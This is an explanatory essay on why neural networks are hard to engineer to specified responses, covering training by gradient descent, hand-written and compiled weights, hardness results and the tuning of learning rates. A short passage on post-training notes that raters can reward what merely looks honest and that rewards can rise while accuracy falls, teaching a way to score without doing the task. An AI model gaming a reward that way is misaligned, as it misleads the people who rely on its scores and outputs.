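# Why neural networks are hard to engineer to specified responses, and how much tuning by hand they need

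## What is a connectionist network, and what does it mean to specify its responses?

A connectionist network, now usually called a neural network, is a system of many simple, connected units. The connections have numerical strengths, called weights, that determine how the system responds to an input. Such networks recognise speech and objects in photographs, and the very large ones known as language models write chatbots' replies. Engineers specify a network's responses indirectly, by choosing its layout, a set of examples and a training procedure. The procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are close enough to the ones the engineers want. Because this control is indirect, particular responses are hard to obtain and take a good deal of trial and error.

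Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, used the word "connectionist" for the view that a nervous system stores what it has learned in its connections, not as coded images of what it has seen. Psychologists were using the word in a related sense by the 1930s, according to The Brains Blog's *Two Questions About the Origins of Connectionism* (2007). McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, credits the phrase "connectionist models" to the computer scientist Jerome Feldman, who introduced it in 1981 and used it again, with Ballard, in 1982.

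### Units, weights and layers

Each unit holds a number, its activation, often between 0 and 1. To work it out, one takes the activation of every unit that sends to this one, multiplies it by the weight of the connection, and adds up the products:

net input = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Here each a is the activation of a sending unit and each w is the weight on its connection. A positive weight raises the receiving unit's net input and a negative weight lowers it. An activation function turns the net input into the unit's activation. The simplest is a step function. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a unit with a threshold of 0.65 takes the value 1 when its net input is 0.7 and 0 when it is 0.2.

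Training usually needs a smoother function than a step, because the procedure must calculate how a small change in a weight would alter the output, and with a step most small changes alter nothing. Thomas and McClelland (2022), in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, describe two common replacements. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1. The rectified linear unit, which helped make networks with many layers trainable, passes on a positive net input unchanged and gives 0 for a negative one.

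Units are usually arranged in layers. Input units take their values from outside the network, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Output units hold the response, and any units in between are hidden units. In a feedforward network, activation passes only from input to output. Hidden layers extend what the network can compute only if their activation functions are nonlinear. McClelland points out that several layers of purely linear units can compute nothing that a single layer cannot. Connecting each of 100 input units to each of 100 output units takes 10,000 weights, more than anyone would want to set by hand.

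### How training changes the weights

Training needs a number that measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones. This number is the loss. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used half the sum of the squared differences:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is the actual output, d is the wanted output, and the sum runs over every output unit and every example. Gradient descent lowers this number step by step. For each weight, the procedure calculates the slope ∂E/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight rose slightly. It then moves the weight the other way:

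Δw = −η · ∂E/∂w

The symbol η stands for the learning rate, which people choose and which sets how large each change is.

For a single layer of weights and an output equal to the net input, the formula reduces to the delta rule: change in weight = learning rate × (wanted output − actual output) × input. Take an output unit with two inputs, 1 and 0.5, and weights of 0.2 and 0.4. Its output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the wanted output is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the error is 0.6, so the first weight increases by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06 and the second by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03. The weights are now 0.26 and 0.43, and the output is 0.26 × 1 + 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.475.

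The first weight changed twice as much because its input was twice as large and so had twice the influence on the output. The step closed an eighth of the gap. Each further step on the same example closes an eighth of the remaining gap, so the output is about 0.84 after ten steps in total. A higher learning rate would get there in fewer steps but could overshoot.

Hidden units complicate this because the examples don't include target values for them. Backpropagation computes the missing error terms. A forward pass computes the activations layer by layer up to the output, and a backward pass then carries the errors from the output units back towards the input. To get a hidden unit's error term, the procedure adds up the error terms of the units it sends to, each multiplied by the connection's weight. It then multiplies this sum by the slope of the hidden unit's activation function. One backward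 pass gives the slope of the error with respect to every weight, however many layers there are. Each weight's update has the same form as in the delta rule: learning rate × error term of the receiving unit × activation of the sending unit.

### Writing a rule and training towards one

Suppose the task is to detect whether a row of six binary digits is symmetrical about its middle. A programmer would write a rule that compares the first digit with the sixth, the second with the fifth and the third with the fourth, and outputs "yes" if every pair matches. Anyone can read this rule, and it produces the response for every row of six digits without listing them.

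Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units on this task, which took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. After training, the weights from mirrored positions into each hidden unit were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row cancelled to zero. The sizes were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which prevented any asymmetrical row from cancelling. The researchers supplied only the rows with their desired outputs, the layout and a few settings, and discovered this elegant solution by inspecting the weights afterwards. As Smolensky writes in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, hidden units are never "told" what their values should be, even during training.

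Much of the design work therefore lies in choosing the examples. McClelland noted that in models of how children's thinking develops, success often depends heavily on the modeller's assumptions about the training experience.

Feldman (1985), in *Energy and the Behavior of Connectionist Models*, called it "exceedingly difficult" to establish that a connectionist model behaves correctly, but added that the same holds for any complex system. Large programs are complex systems too, so the contrast between networks and programs should not be overstated. They differ more in how errors can be corrected. A programmer who sees a wrong response can look for the instruction that caused it, whereas a network's response depends on weights that also affect many other responses.

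### Three things one can specify

Specifying a network's responses can mean asking for a particular output for each input on a list, the right output for inputs that are not on the list, or a behaviour described in words, such as "be honest". Each is harder to get than the one before.

Training can directly use a specification that lists inputs with their wanted outputs, and on the whole this is the part of the problem it handles well. The loss measures how closely the network's outputs match the list, and anyone can check the result by running the network on each input. Even so, the network's layout may allow no set of weights that gets every item right. The same weights also serve every input, so a step that helps one example changes the responses to others. In the worked example, the step that raised the output for (1, 0.5) also raised the output for (0, 1) from 0.40 to 0.43, which nobody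 had asked for. Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves although better sets exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues found bad local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few connections avoided them.

Inputs that are not on the list are harder because the list does not determine how the network responds to them. In the worked example, any pair of weights for which w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1 gives the wanted output exactly. Training that starts from (0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.68, 0.64), and training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.4), both with zero loss. Yet for the input (0, 1), the first network gives 0.64 and the second gives 0.4, and the specification gives no reason to prefer either output.

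A network's generalisation is how it responds to inputs outside its training examples. Engineers usually measure it with held-out test data, which are examples they keep out of training and use only for checking. Rumelhart and colleagues did this with two family trees, one English and one Italian, which had the same structure. The trees yielded 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". Colin has two aunts, and the network had to activate both. After training on 100 of the facts, the network got the remaining four right. Its hidden units had come to encode features such as a person's generation and branch of the family, and these carried over from one tree to the other. But four facts make a very small test, and they came from the same two families as the training facts. Held-out data can only sample the unlisted inputs, and it is usually a sample of those most similar to the listed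 ones. The symmetry task avoided this problem because all 64 possible inputs were on the list, but it is impossible to list every photograph or every sentence.

The instruction "be honest" does not come with a list of inputs and correct outputs, or with a loss function. Someone has to decide what honesty requires in particular cases and turn those decisions into something that training can use. Developers of language models do this after a long first stage, pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Pre-training does have listed inputs and outputs, since the text supplies each next word, but it does not produce a model that answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a model fresh from pre-training is asked for the capital of France and may continue with a question about the capital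 of Germany.

Post-training, the later training that shapes how the model answers and acts, accounts for a growing share of the improvement in capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a list of prompts paired with the kind of responses wanted. Reinforcement learning doesn't use such a list. Instead, the model produces its own responses, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

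In the version that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes, people rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Its predictions serve as the score. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) presents this as a remedy for the uneven quality of written examples and their limited ability to capture finer preferences. That seems fair, since people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written.

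But the word "honest" now affects the weights only indirectly, through raters and a reward model. A rater who cannot check a claim can judge only whether it looks honest. The reward model has to score responses that no rater ranked, and the language model has to respond to prompts that were not in its training. Describing a behaviour in words therefore raises the problem of unlisted inputs for both models, as well as the problem of saying what the words mean.

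Some behaviours can be specified more directly because a program can check them, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, treats reinforcement learning with such checks as a separate branch of post-training. Nobody has a program that checks honesty in general. Even when a program can compute a score, a higher score doesn't guarantee the result the designer wanted. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

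### Tuning and fine-tuning

Tuning here means choosing training settings by trying them and looking at the results. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network that has already had some training, which changes its weights. In the worked example, trying a learning rate of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would be tuning, and training the network with weights 0.26 and 0.43 on a new example would be fine-tuning.

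Hyperparameters are the settings that training does not learn, and even small experiments have several. For the family trees, Rumelhart and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.005 for the first 20 passes and 0.01 after that, and they chose to shrink every weight by 0.2% after each change. Researchers also tune the data and, in reinforcement learning, the rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* calls the training of connectionist networks "a fine art" that may depend on subtle adjustment of the algorithm and the training set.

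Researchers use "tuning" for changing a network's weights as well as for adjusting its training settings by hand. McClelland wrote in 1988 of learning rules for "tuning connections", by which he meant changing the weights. Practitioners today call supervised fine-tuning "instruction tuning" and training on human rankings "preference tuning", and both are fine-tuning in the sense used here. Fine-tuning also involves tuning by hand, because somebody has to choose the learning rate and dataset for each run. A developer who fine-tunes a model towards honesty may repeat the same fine-tuning many times and tune the settings between runs.

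## Can the right weights be written down or calculated?

For some tasks, a person can write down every weight of a network without training it. This works when the person knows a procedure for the task and can break it into steps small enough for single units to carry out. Otherwise, the weights have to be learned from examples. Training may then fail to find suitable weights, or none may exist for the chosen layout.

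### Logic units and a network for XOR

The earliest artificial neural networks had no training procedure. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described units that are either on or off. A unit switches on when the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active. With two excitatory inputs, a threshold of 2 gives AND, because both inputs must be on, and a threshold of 1 gives OR. An inhibitory input gives NOT. AND, OR and NOT can express any formula of propositional logic, so a designer who can state the desired response as such a formula can build a network for it unit by unit.

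XOR, or "exclusive or", shows why a network can need more than one layer. The output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ switches on when its net input exceeds a threshold θ. The unit must stay off for (0, 0), so θ cannot be negative. It must switch on for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. Since θ is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so any weights that meet these conditions wrongly switch the unit on for (1, 1).

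Two hidden units solve the problem. Let step(z) be 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and set:

h₁ = step(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

h₂ = step(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

y = step(h₁ − h₂ − 0.5)

The first hidden unit computes OR, the second computes AND, and the output unit computes "OR but not AND".

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
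| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The whole network consists of six weights and three thresholds, and each of the nine numbers has a reason that its designer can state.

### Compiling a program into weights

Setting weights one at a time soon becomes impractical, but a compiler can set them automatically. An ordinary compiler translates a readable program into instructions for a processor. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents one that translates programs into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with feedforward layers, which compute something new at each position separately.

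Tracr's programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to these layers. One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Its first instruction marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, which takes a feedforward layer. Its second averages the marks of all positions up to and including the current one, which takes an attention layer. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

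To compile a program, Tracr graphs its operations and lists the values that each one can produce. It replaces each operation with a block from a hand-engineered library, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each result is computed before it is needed. Each variable gets its own place in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, so that no two variables interfere. For the "x" program, this list has 14 entries, of which 12 encode the input and two hold the program's variables. Tracr then fills in the weight matrices. Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs that sort numbers and check parentheses. They wanted networks with known workings on which to test interpretability methods, which are methods for finding out what a trained network computes.

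*A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists several of Tracr's assumptions that current language models violate, and compiles exact circuits into a pre-trained model. According to *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026), other projects have put a processor and a file system into the weights of Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. LM2 also compiles in the calculations of a smaller network, which first has to learn them by training. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, still counts the scale of the programs and the variety of operations among the approach's significant limits.

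Networks written by hand can be very small when the algorithm is simple. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test pairs. He began by asking two coding agents to train one, and they produced networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters (the adjustable numbers of a network, chiefly its weights). The leaderboard now lists a trained network with 62 parameters and a hand-written one with only 10. These counts somewhat understate the size of both kinds of network, because a parameter used in several places counts once and a fixed code for the positions of the digits doesn't count at all.

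The people who wrote these networks by hand knew how addition works. A network has to pair up matching digits, add each pair and pass on the carry. Several entries use a position code designed to pair the right digits. Papailiopoulos explains the gap in size by noting that hand-written weights don't have to be ones that gradient descent could find. A network may therefore be able to represent a solution that training doesn't reach.

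### Language models that write weights

Until recently, the translator in such work was either a person or a compiler for a formal language. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) recounts that on 2 November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the term "weight-space programming" for having a general-purpose language model read and write weights directly. The researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write a network that plays a version of the video game Breakout.

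*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra received the game's source code and had to produce all the weights in one reply, without running any code. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, against 517 in the original report. The MIT group's trained network had scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning. That was probably a weak comparison, since other researchers report Breakout scores above 600 for a well-tuned version of the same training method.

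The written networks have little in common with trained ones. For its original Breakout network, Astra in effect devised a strategy for the game and translated it into weights. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights differ from zero. In the first layer, two units detect the ball's direction and another four compute where it will come down. The second layer steers the paddle to that spot. Goworek and colleagues gave these weights to two language models, which translated them into short programs. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

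Reading handwritten digits is a different kind of task, because nobody can write a short list of rules for which arrangements of ink make a 9. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write weights for it under the same conditions, without access to the images. Its networks had a first layer of rough detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and identified 49.6% of the test digits on average. Guessing would give 10%, so general knowledge of what digits look like helped. A few lines of code that compared each image with the average image of every digit did much better, at 82.0%, and a trained network of the same layout reached 96.7%.

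The same limit appears even when the rules are known. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, gave language models the source code of 20 unpublished games and asked for weights for a fixed network with 57,289 parameters. The best model's networks solved 56% of episodes on levels the model had not seen. Ordinary Python programs written by the four strongest models solved 97–100%. When the models could design their own networks, the four strongest reached 68–90%, but 93% of the parameters were exactly zero and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls these networks "programs in network form". The protocol forbade fitting and search, which favours networks of this kind.

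Lehmann tried to improve the written weights in the fixed network by training them with a standard reinforcement learning method, but the first update removed most of their success. Random changes of the same size did similar damage. When he asked for weights that could withstand noise, two of three models produced far sturdier ones, but the first update to those weights was 10 to 100 times larger and still did most of the damage.

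*A Programming Paradigm for Fuzzy Functions* presents a compiler for tasks that have no clean rules, such as deciding which lines of a computer log deserve an alert. It turns a description of the task in words into a small set of added weights for a fixed language model. The compiler is itself a network of about 4 billion parameters, though, and its user doesn't need to know an algorithm because that network was already trained on 10 million examples.

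### A formula that also stores the opposite

Even an exact formula for the weights can produce responses that nobody requested. The physicist John Hopfield described a network in 1982 that stores patterns and recovers a complete pattern from a damaged copy. In a common version, each unit is +1 or −1 and has a connection to every other unit. The weight between units i and j comes straight from the patterns:

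wᵢⱼ = Σ sᵢsⱼ

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the values of the two units in a pattern, and the sum runs over all the patterns to be stored. To recall a pattern, the network starts from the damaged copy, and each unit in turn takes the sign of its net input until no unit changes.

Suppose the only pattern to store is (+1, −1, +1, −1). The weights from units 2, 3 and 4 to unit 1 are −1, +1 and −1. When the network holds the pattern, the net input to unit 1 is (−1)(−1) + (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = 3, which is positive, so unit 1 stays at +1. The other three units keep their values for the same reason, so the network has stored the pattern.

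Reversing every sign gives (−1, +1, −1, +1). The net input to unit 1 becomes −3, so that unit stays at −1, and the other units also keep their values. Storing the pattern has therefore stored its negative too. The formula gives both the same weights, because reversing both sᵢ and sⱼ leaves their product unchanged. If the stored pattern is a black letter on a white background, a badly damaged copy can settle into a white letter on black. Storing several patterns can also create stable mixtures of them.

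A designer who knows about the negatives can work around them, for example by adding a unit that is +1 in every wanted pattern and treating −1 there as a warning. But the formula produces the negatives as surely as the wanted memories, and a designer who checked only the listed patterns would not find them.

### What the perceptron theorem guarantees

When nobody knows the algorithm, the weights have to be learned from examples. The first strong guarantee for this kind of learning concerned Rosenblatt's perceptron, which in its simplest form is a single threshold unit with adjustable weights. Its training rule changes the weights only after a mistake. It adds the input values to the weights if the unit should have been on and subtracts them if it should have been off. An extra input that is always 1 lets the rule learn the threshold in the same way.

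For OR, the rule starts with all weights at zero and goes through the four inputs in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). It makes four corrections over three passes and ends with weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 0. The fourth pass produces no errors, so the weights stop changing.

Rosenblatt's perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that the rule will reach such a point after a finite number of corrections, as long as some set of weights gets every example right. For two inputs, such weights exist if a straight line separates all the "on" examples from all the "off" examples. With more inputs, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

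The usual proof is short. Treat the weights as an arrow w, and give every "off" example a minus sign, so that a correct response always means a positive net input. Let u be an arrow of length 1 that gets every example right, let γ be the smallest net input it gives to any of them, and let R be the length of the longest example. Each correction adds an example to w, which moves w at least γ further in the direction of u. After k corrections from zero, w is therefore at least kγ long. A correction happens only when the example doesn't already point the same way as w, and adding it then raises the square of w's length by at most R². After k corrections, w is therefore at most R√k long. Both can hold only if kγ ≤ R√k, which gives

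k ≤ (R/γ)²

The guarantee holds for any order of the examples and any starting weights, but it depends on γ, which nobody knows before finding a solution. If the two groups of examples lie very close together, γ is small and the number of corrections can be very large. If no separating line exists, as for XOR, the rule keeps changing the weights forever.

XOR needs hidden units, which the perceptron convergence theorem doesn't cover. The perceptron rule doesn't identify which hidden unit caused an error. Backpropagation computes an error term for every hidden unit, but there is no comparable guarantee that gradient descent will find a solution whenever one exists.

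### The loading problem

In 1987 the computer scientist J. Stephen Judd asked how hard it is, in general, to fit a network with hidden units to examples. The task, called the loading problem, is to decide whether a network with a given layout has weights that produce the wanted output for every input on a list. Judd proved that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most researchers believe none exists. Planning the shortest route through many cities is a well-known example. Judd's problem stays NP-complete even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the items right.

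Judd's proof used irregular networks that grew with the number of inputs. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, by Blum and Rivest, shows that training is NP-complete even for a simple network. Their network has any number of binary inputs but only three threshold units, two hidden and one output, much like the XOR network above.

The proof shows that anyone who could quickly load this network could quickly solve a puzzle already known to be NP-complete. The puzzle is to divide a group of people between two rooms so that no committee has all its members in the same room. In the training examples, the network has one input for each person. The output should be "off" when exactly one person's input is 1, and "on" when every input is 0 or when the members of one committee, and nobody else, have 1s.

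With three people, and with one committee of the first and second and another of the second and third, the second person can take one room and the other two people the other. Blum and Rivest's construction turns this seating plan into weights:

h₁ = step(−x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ + 0.5)

h₂ = step(3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ + 0.5)

The output unit computes AND. The first hidden unit switches off for the first or third person alone, and the second switches off for the second person alone. Both hidden units stay on for both committees.

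The translation also works backwards. If one hidden unit switched off for each member of a committee separately, each member's weight would be negative enough to switch the unit off, and the weights together would switch it off for the whole committee, which is supposed to be "on". So no hidden unit can switch off for every member separately, and any weights that fit the examples give a valid seating plan. A few additional inputs and examples rule out solutions in which the output unit does something other than AND.

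This result concerns the worst case. Unless fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems, every training procedure for this network will do badly on some sets of examples once the number of inputs is large. The result doesn't show that typical sets are hard. Examples constructed to defeat a training procedure have little in common with photographs or sentences, where nearby inputs mostly call for similar outputs. Engineers also seldom need every item right, although Judd's two-thirds result shows that lowering the standard doesn't help in the worst case.

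More importantly, the proof holds the network fixed, while an engineer can choose another one. Blum and Rivest give a striking example. Loading remains NP-complete if the output unit computes XOR and the inputs can take three values. Yet a single perceptron can fit any examples that this network can fit, provided that it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and its weights take only a reasonable amount of time to calculate. For XOR itself, adding the product x₁x₂ as an input gives a solution without hidden units:

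y = step(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5)

For (1, 1) the net input is 1 + 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the unit stays off. Blum and Rivest conclude that it is important to find an appropriate network and a suitable input encoding, which leaves part of the difficulty to the designer.

Their proof covers threshold units, and they left open whether it extends to sigmoids in the same small network. In *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, Abrahamsen considers a related question that is closer to everyday training, whether any weights can bring the total error below a given level. This is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is probably even harder than the NP-complete problems. This result also applies to the worst case.

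### The same network from different starting weights

Training can also fail on problems small enough to solve by hand. Rumelhart and colleagues had reported that gradient descent rarely got stuck in a poor local minimum. Kolen and Pollack (1990), in *Backpropagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, tested how far this depends on the starting weights. They trained networks with two inputs, two hidden units and one output on XOR, which they knew such networks could solve. Each network had nine adjustable numbers, as many as the hand-written one above.

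Kolen and Pollack drew the starting weights at random between −ρ and +ρ and tried 19 values of ρ, from 0.1 to 10. They combined these with two learning rates and three levels of momentum, which carries part of each weight change over into the next. For each of the 114 combinations, they trained between 8 and 8,355 networks, depending on how much computer time was free. They counted a run as a success if all four outputs were on the correct side of 0.5 within 50,000 passes through the examples.

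When ρ was 0.5 or less, few runs failed. When it was between 2 and 4, between 5% and 50% of them failed. The layout, the examples and the training rule were the same throughout, so the failures at large ρ came from the starting weights. Researchers at the time usually chose 0.5 or less, and Kolen and Pollack concluded that Rumelhart's good experience depended on this narrow range.

In a second set of experiments, Kolen and Pollack fixed seven of the nine starting values and varied the other two from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.1. Each map showed how quickly training succeeded from 40,000 starting points. In many maps, the boundaries between good and bad regions were intricate and showed more detail at each magnification. Even for the simpler OR function, training from two almost identical starting points could produce networks with quite different weights.

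These maps call for some caution because Kolen and Pollack chose interesting slices, mostly with learning rates of about 3, which are very high by today's standards. They also stopped each run after 200 passes, so some runs that seemed to fail may only have been slow. The first experiment, which allowed up to 50,000 passes, is better evidence that training can fail outright or take impractically long.

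Kolen and Pollack thought the sensitivity hardly mattered to engineers. An engineer who finds good weights can copy them exactly, and retraining a network this small from a new starting point takes little computation. The sensitivity mattered more to scientists, because a published result might depend on starting weights that nobody had recorded.

### Why larger networks usually fit their examples

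Two hidden units are barely enough for a network to compute XOR. Larger networks usually reach a low loss on their training examples from ordinary random starting weights, which seems to contradict the hardness results. They succeed mainly because many different settings of their weights fit the examples.

With enough hidden units, one can write down weights that fit any consistent list of binary inputs and yes-or-no outputs. Each "yes" example gets its own hidden unit, which switches on for that input and no other. For XOR, these units are step(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) and step(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5), and the output unit switches on if either is on. For longer inputs, the weight is +1 wherever the example has a 1 and −1 wherever it has a 0, and the threshold is 0.5 less than the number of 1s. Loading is no longer hard, because a network with as many hidden units as it needs can always fit the list.

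A similar calculation works for numerical outputs. Suppose there are N different examples and N sigmoid hidden units with fixed random weights and thresholds. Each example's hidden activations give one linear equation in the N output weights. With random hidden weights, these N equations almost always have an exact solution. Gradient descent could also find it, because the squared error has no separate local minima when only the output weights change, but it might take a great many steps.

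Practical networks rarely have one hidden unit per example in a layer, and training normally changes all their weights at once, so this argument doesn't prove that training them will succeed. It does suggest that size helps because extra units add weights to change, which gives training more ways to reduce each error and makes it less likely to reach a point where no small change helps. This agrees with what Rumelhart and colleagues saw in the 1980s, when a few extra connections removed the bad local minima. Extra units don't always speed up training, however, and Kolen and Pollack cite a report that they slowed it down.

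The network with one hidden unit per "yes" example fits the examples it was built from perfectly but doesn't generalize, because it outputs "no" for every other input. If it had been built from the 100 family facts in Rumelhart's experiment, it would have missed all four of the remaining facts, which the trained network got right.

Lehmann's trained networks also generalised poorly. When his fixed network was trained on only some levels of each game, it solved at most 11% of the held-out episodes. Its layout was not the obstacle, because it could learn the held-out levels when training included them. Changing the colours and drawing style, with the rules unchanged, lowered its success rate by 34 to 79 percentage points even on levels used in training. The same change lowered the success rate of weights written by language models by at most 8 points. However, the language models had been given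 the rules in the source code, while the trained networks had been trained on only 15 to 30 starting positions per game.

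## Which settings do people choose, and why do small changes matter?

Before a network can learn weights from examples, somebody has to choose its layout, the size of its random starting weights, the learning rate and many other settings. A short calculation can explain how a small change to some of these settings ruins a training run. Researchers learned how much others matter only by running the same training many times.

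### What people choose

According to Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, learning algorithms for neural networks may seem to involve "many bells and whistles". These are the main ones:

| Setting | What people decide | What a bad choice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | number and width of layers, activation function, connections | leave no weights that fit the examples |
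| Starting weights | size of the random starting values | make signals explode or fade between layers |
| Optimiser | formula that turns slopes into weight changes | slow down progress in some directions |
| Learning rate and schedule | size of each change, and how it varies during training | make the loss grow, or waste most of the run |
| Batch size | number of examples averaged for each change | make the changes noisy, or use up computation on too few of them |
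| Regularisation | penalties or random disturbances that discourage memorising | let the network memorise, or keep it from learning |
| Data mixture | sources of examples and their proportions | leave gaps in what the network learns |
| Stopping time | number of steps | end training too early, or let the network overfit |
| Reward (in reinforcement learning) | what earns a score, and how large the scores are | teach a way to score without doing the task |

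Plain gradient descent is the simplest optimiser. Adam, a very common one, keeps a running average of each weight's slope and another of its squared slope, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This gives each weight its own step size.

The developers of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, trained the models on a collection of English documents containing about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) reused these settings in *PolyPythias* to train many more copies. Each training step averaged the weight change over 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The learning rate rose for roughly the first 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve, and training stopped after 143,000 steps.

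The effect of changing any one setting is hard to predict. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, attribute this to the indirect connection between settings and performance. A regularisation penalty, for example, is part of the training loss, but it affects performance on held-out data only through the weights that training produces. Performance can therefore jump even when the setting changes smoothly.

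### How large a step can be

The learning rate has a limit that one can derive in a few lines. Suppose that the loss depends on a single weight as ½λw², a bowl with its lowest point at w = 0. The number λ is the curvature, which says how steeply the sides rise. The slope at w is λw, so a step of gradient descent takes the weight to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If η is 1/λ, the weight reaches the bottom in one step. If η is between 1/λ and 2/λ, the weight overshoots but lands closer to the bottom than it was. If η is above 2/λ, each step moves the weight further from the bottom, so training converges only if η is below 2/λ. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) explained this limit to practitioners.

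The first worked example, with inputs of 1 and 0.5, fits this pattern. The curvature along the line its weights moved along was 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so a learning rate of 0.1 closed an eighth of the gap at each step. A rate of 0.8 would have closed the gap in one step, and any rate above 1.6 would have made the error grow.

The loss can curve much more sharply along some directions in weight space than along others. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Gradient descent converges in the first direction only if the learning rate η is below 2/100 = 0.02. At η = 0.021, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum in that direction by 1 − 100 × 0.021 = −1.1. The weights jump across the minimum and land 10% further from it each time, so after 50 steps they are 117 times as far away as at the start.

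At η = 0.019 the factor is −0.9, and the jumps die down. But each step multiplies the distance in the flat direction by only 1 − 0.019 = 0.981, so shrinking it tenfold takes about 120 steps. If the flat direction were the only one, a learning rate of 1 would reach the minimum in a single step. The best rate for the two directions together, about 0.0198, is just below the point where training fails, and it only reduces the 120 steps to about 115.

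Differences in curvature like this can easily arise by accident. For a unit whose output equals its net input, the curvature along each weight is the average square of that weight's input. Recording one length in centimetres and a similar one in millimetres makes the second input ten times as large, so the loss is a hundred times as curved along its weight.

Inputs with a large average cause trouble too. With 100 independent inputs, each with an average of 1 and a variance of 1, the curvature is 101 in the direction that increases all the weights equally and 1 in any direction that leaves their sum unchanged. Subtracting the average from every input reduces the 101 to 1. Adam's separate step sizes can compensate for inputs in different units, but they help less when a steep direction involves many weights at once.

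Real loss surfaces are more complicated than a quadratic bowl, but Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky write in *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent* that a piece of such a bowl is usually a very good approximation locally. The limit therefore applies near the current weights, though nobody knows λ in advance and it changes as the weights move. A rate that works halfway through training may be too high at the start, which is one reason developers raise the learning rate gradually.

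### How large the starting weights should be

Starting weights have to differ from one another, because two hidden units with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical changes at every step and act as a single unit. Random values prevent this, but their size has to suit the network's layout.

If a unit has n inputs and its weights are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of v, the variance of its net input is nv times the average square of the activations. As long as the units respond almost linearly, each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by nv. Fifty layers multiply it by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, if nv is 1.1, and by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, if nv is 0.9. Weights only 5% too large or too small have this effect, because the variance depends on the square of their size.

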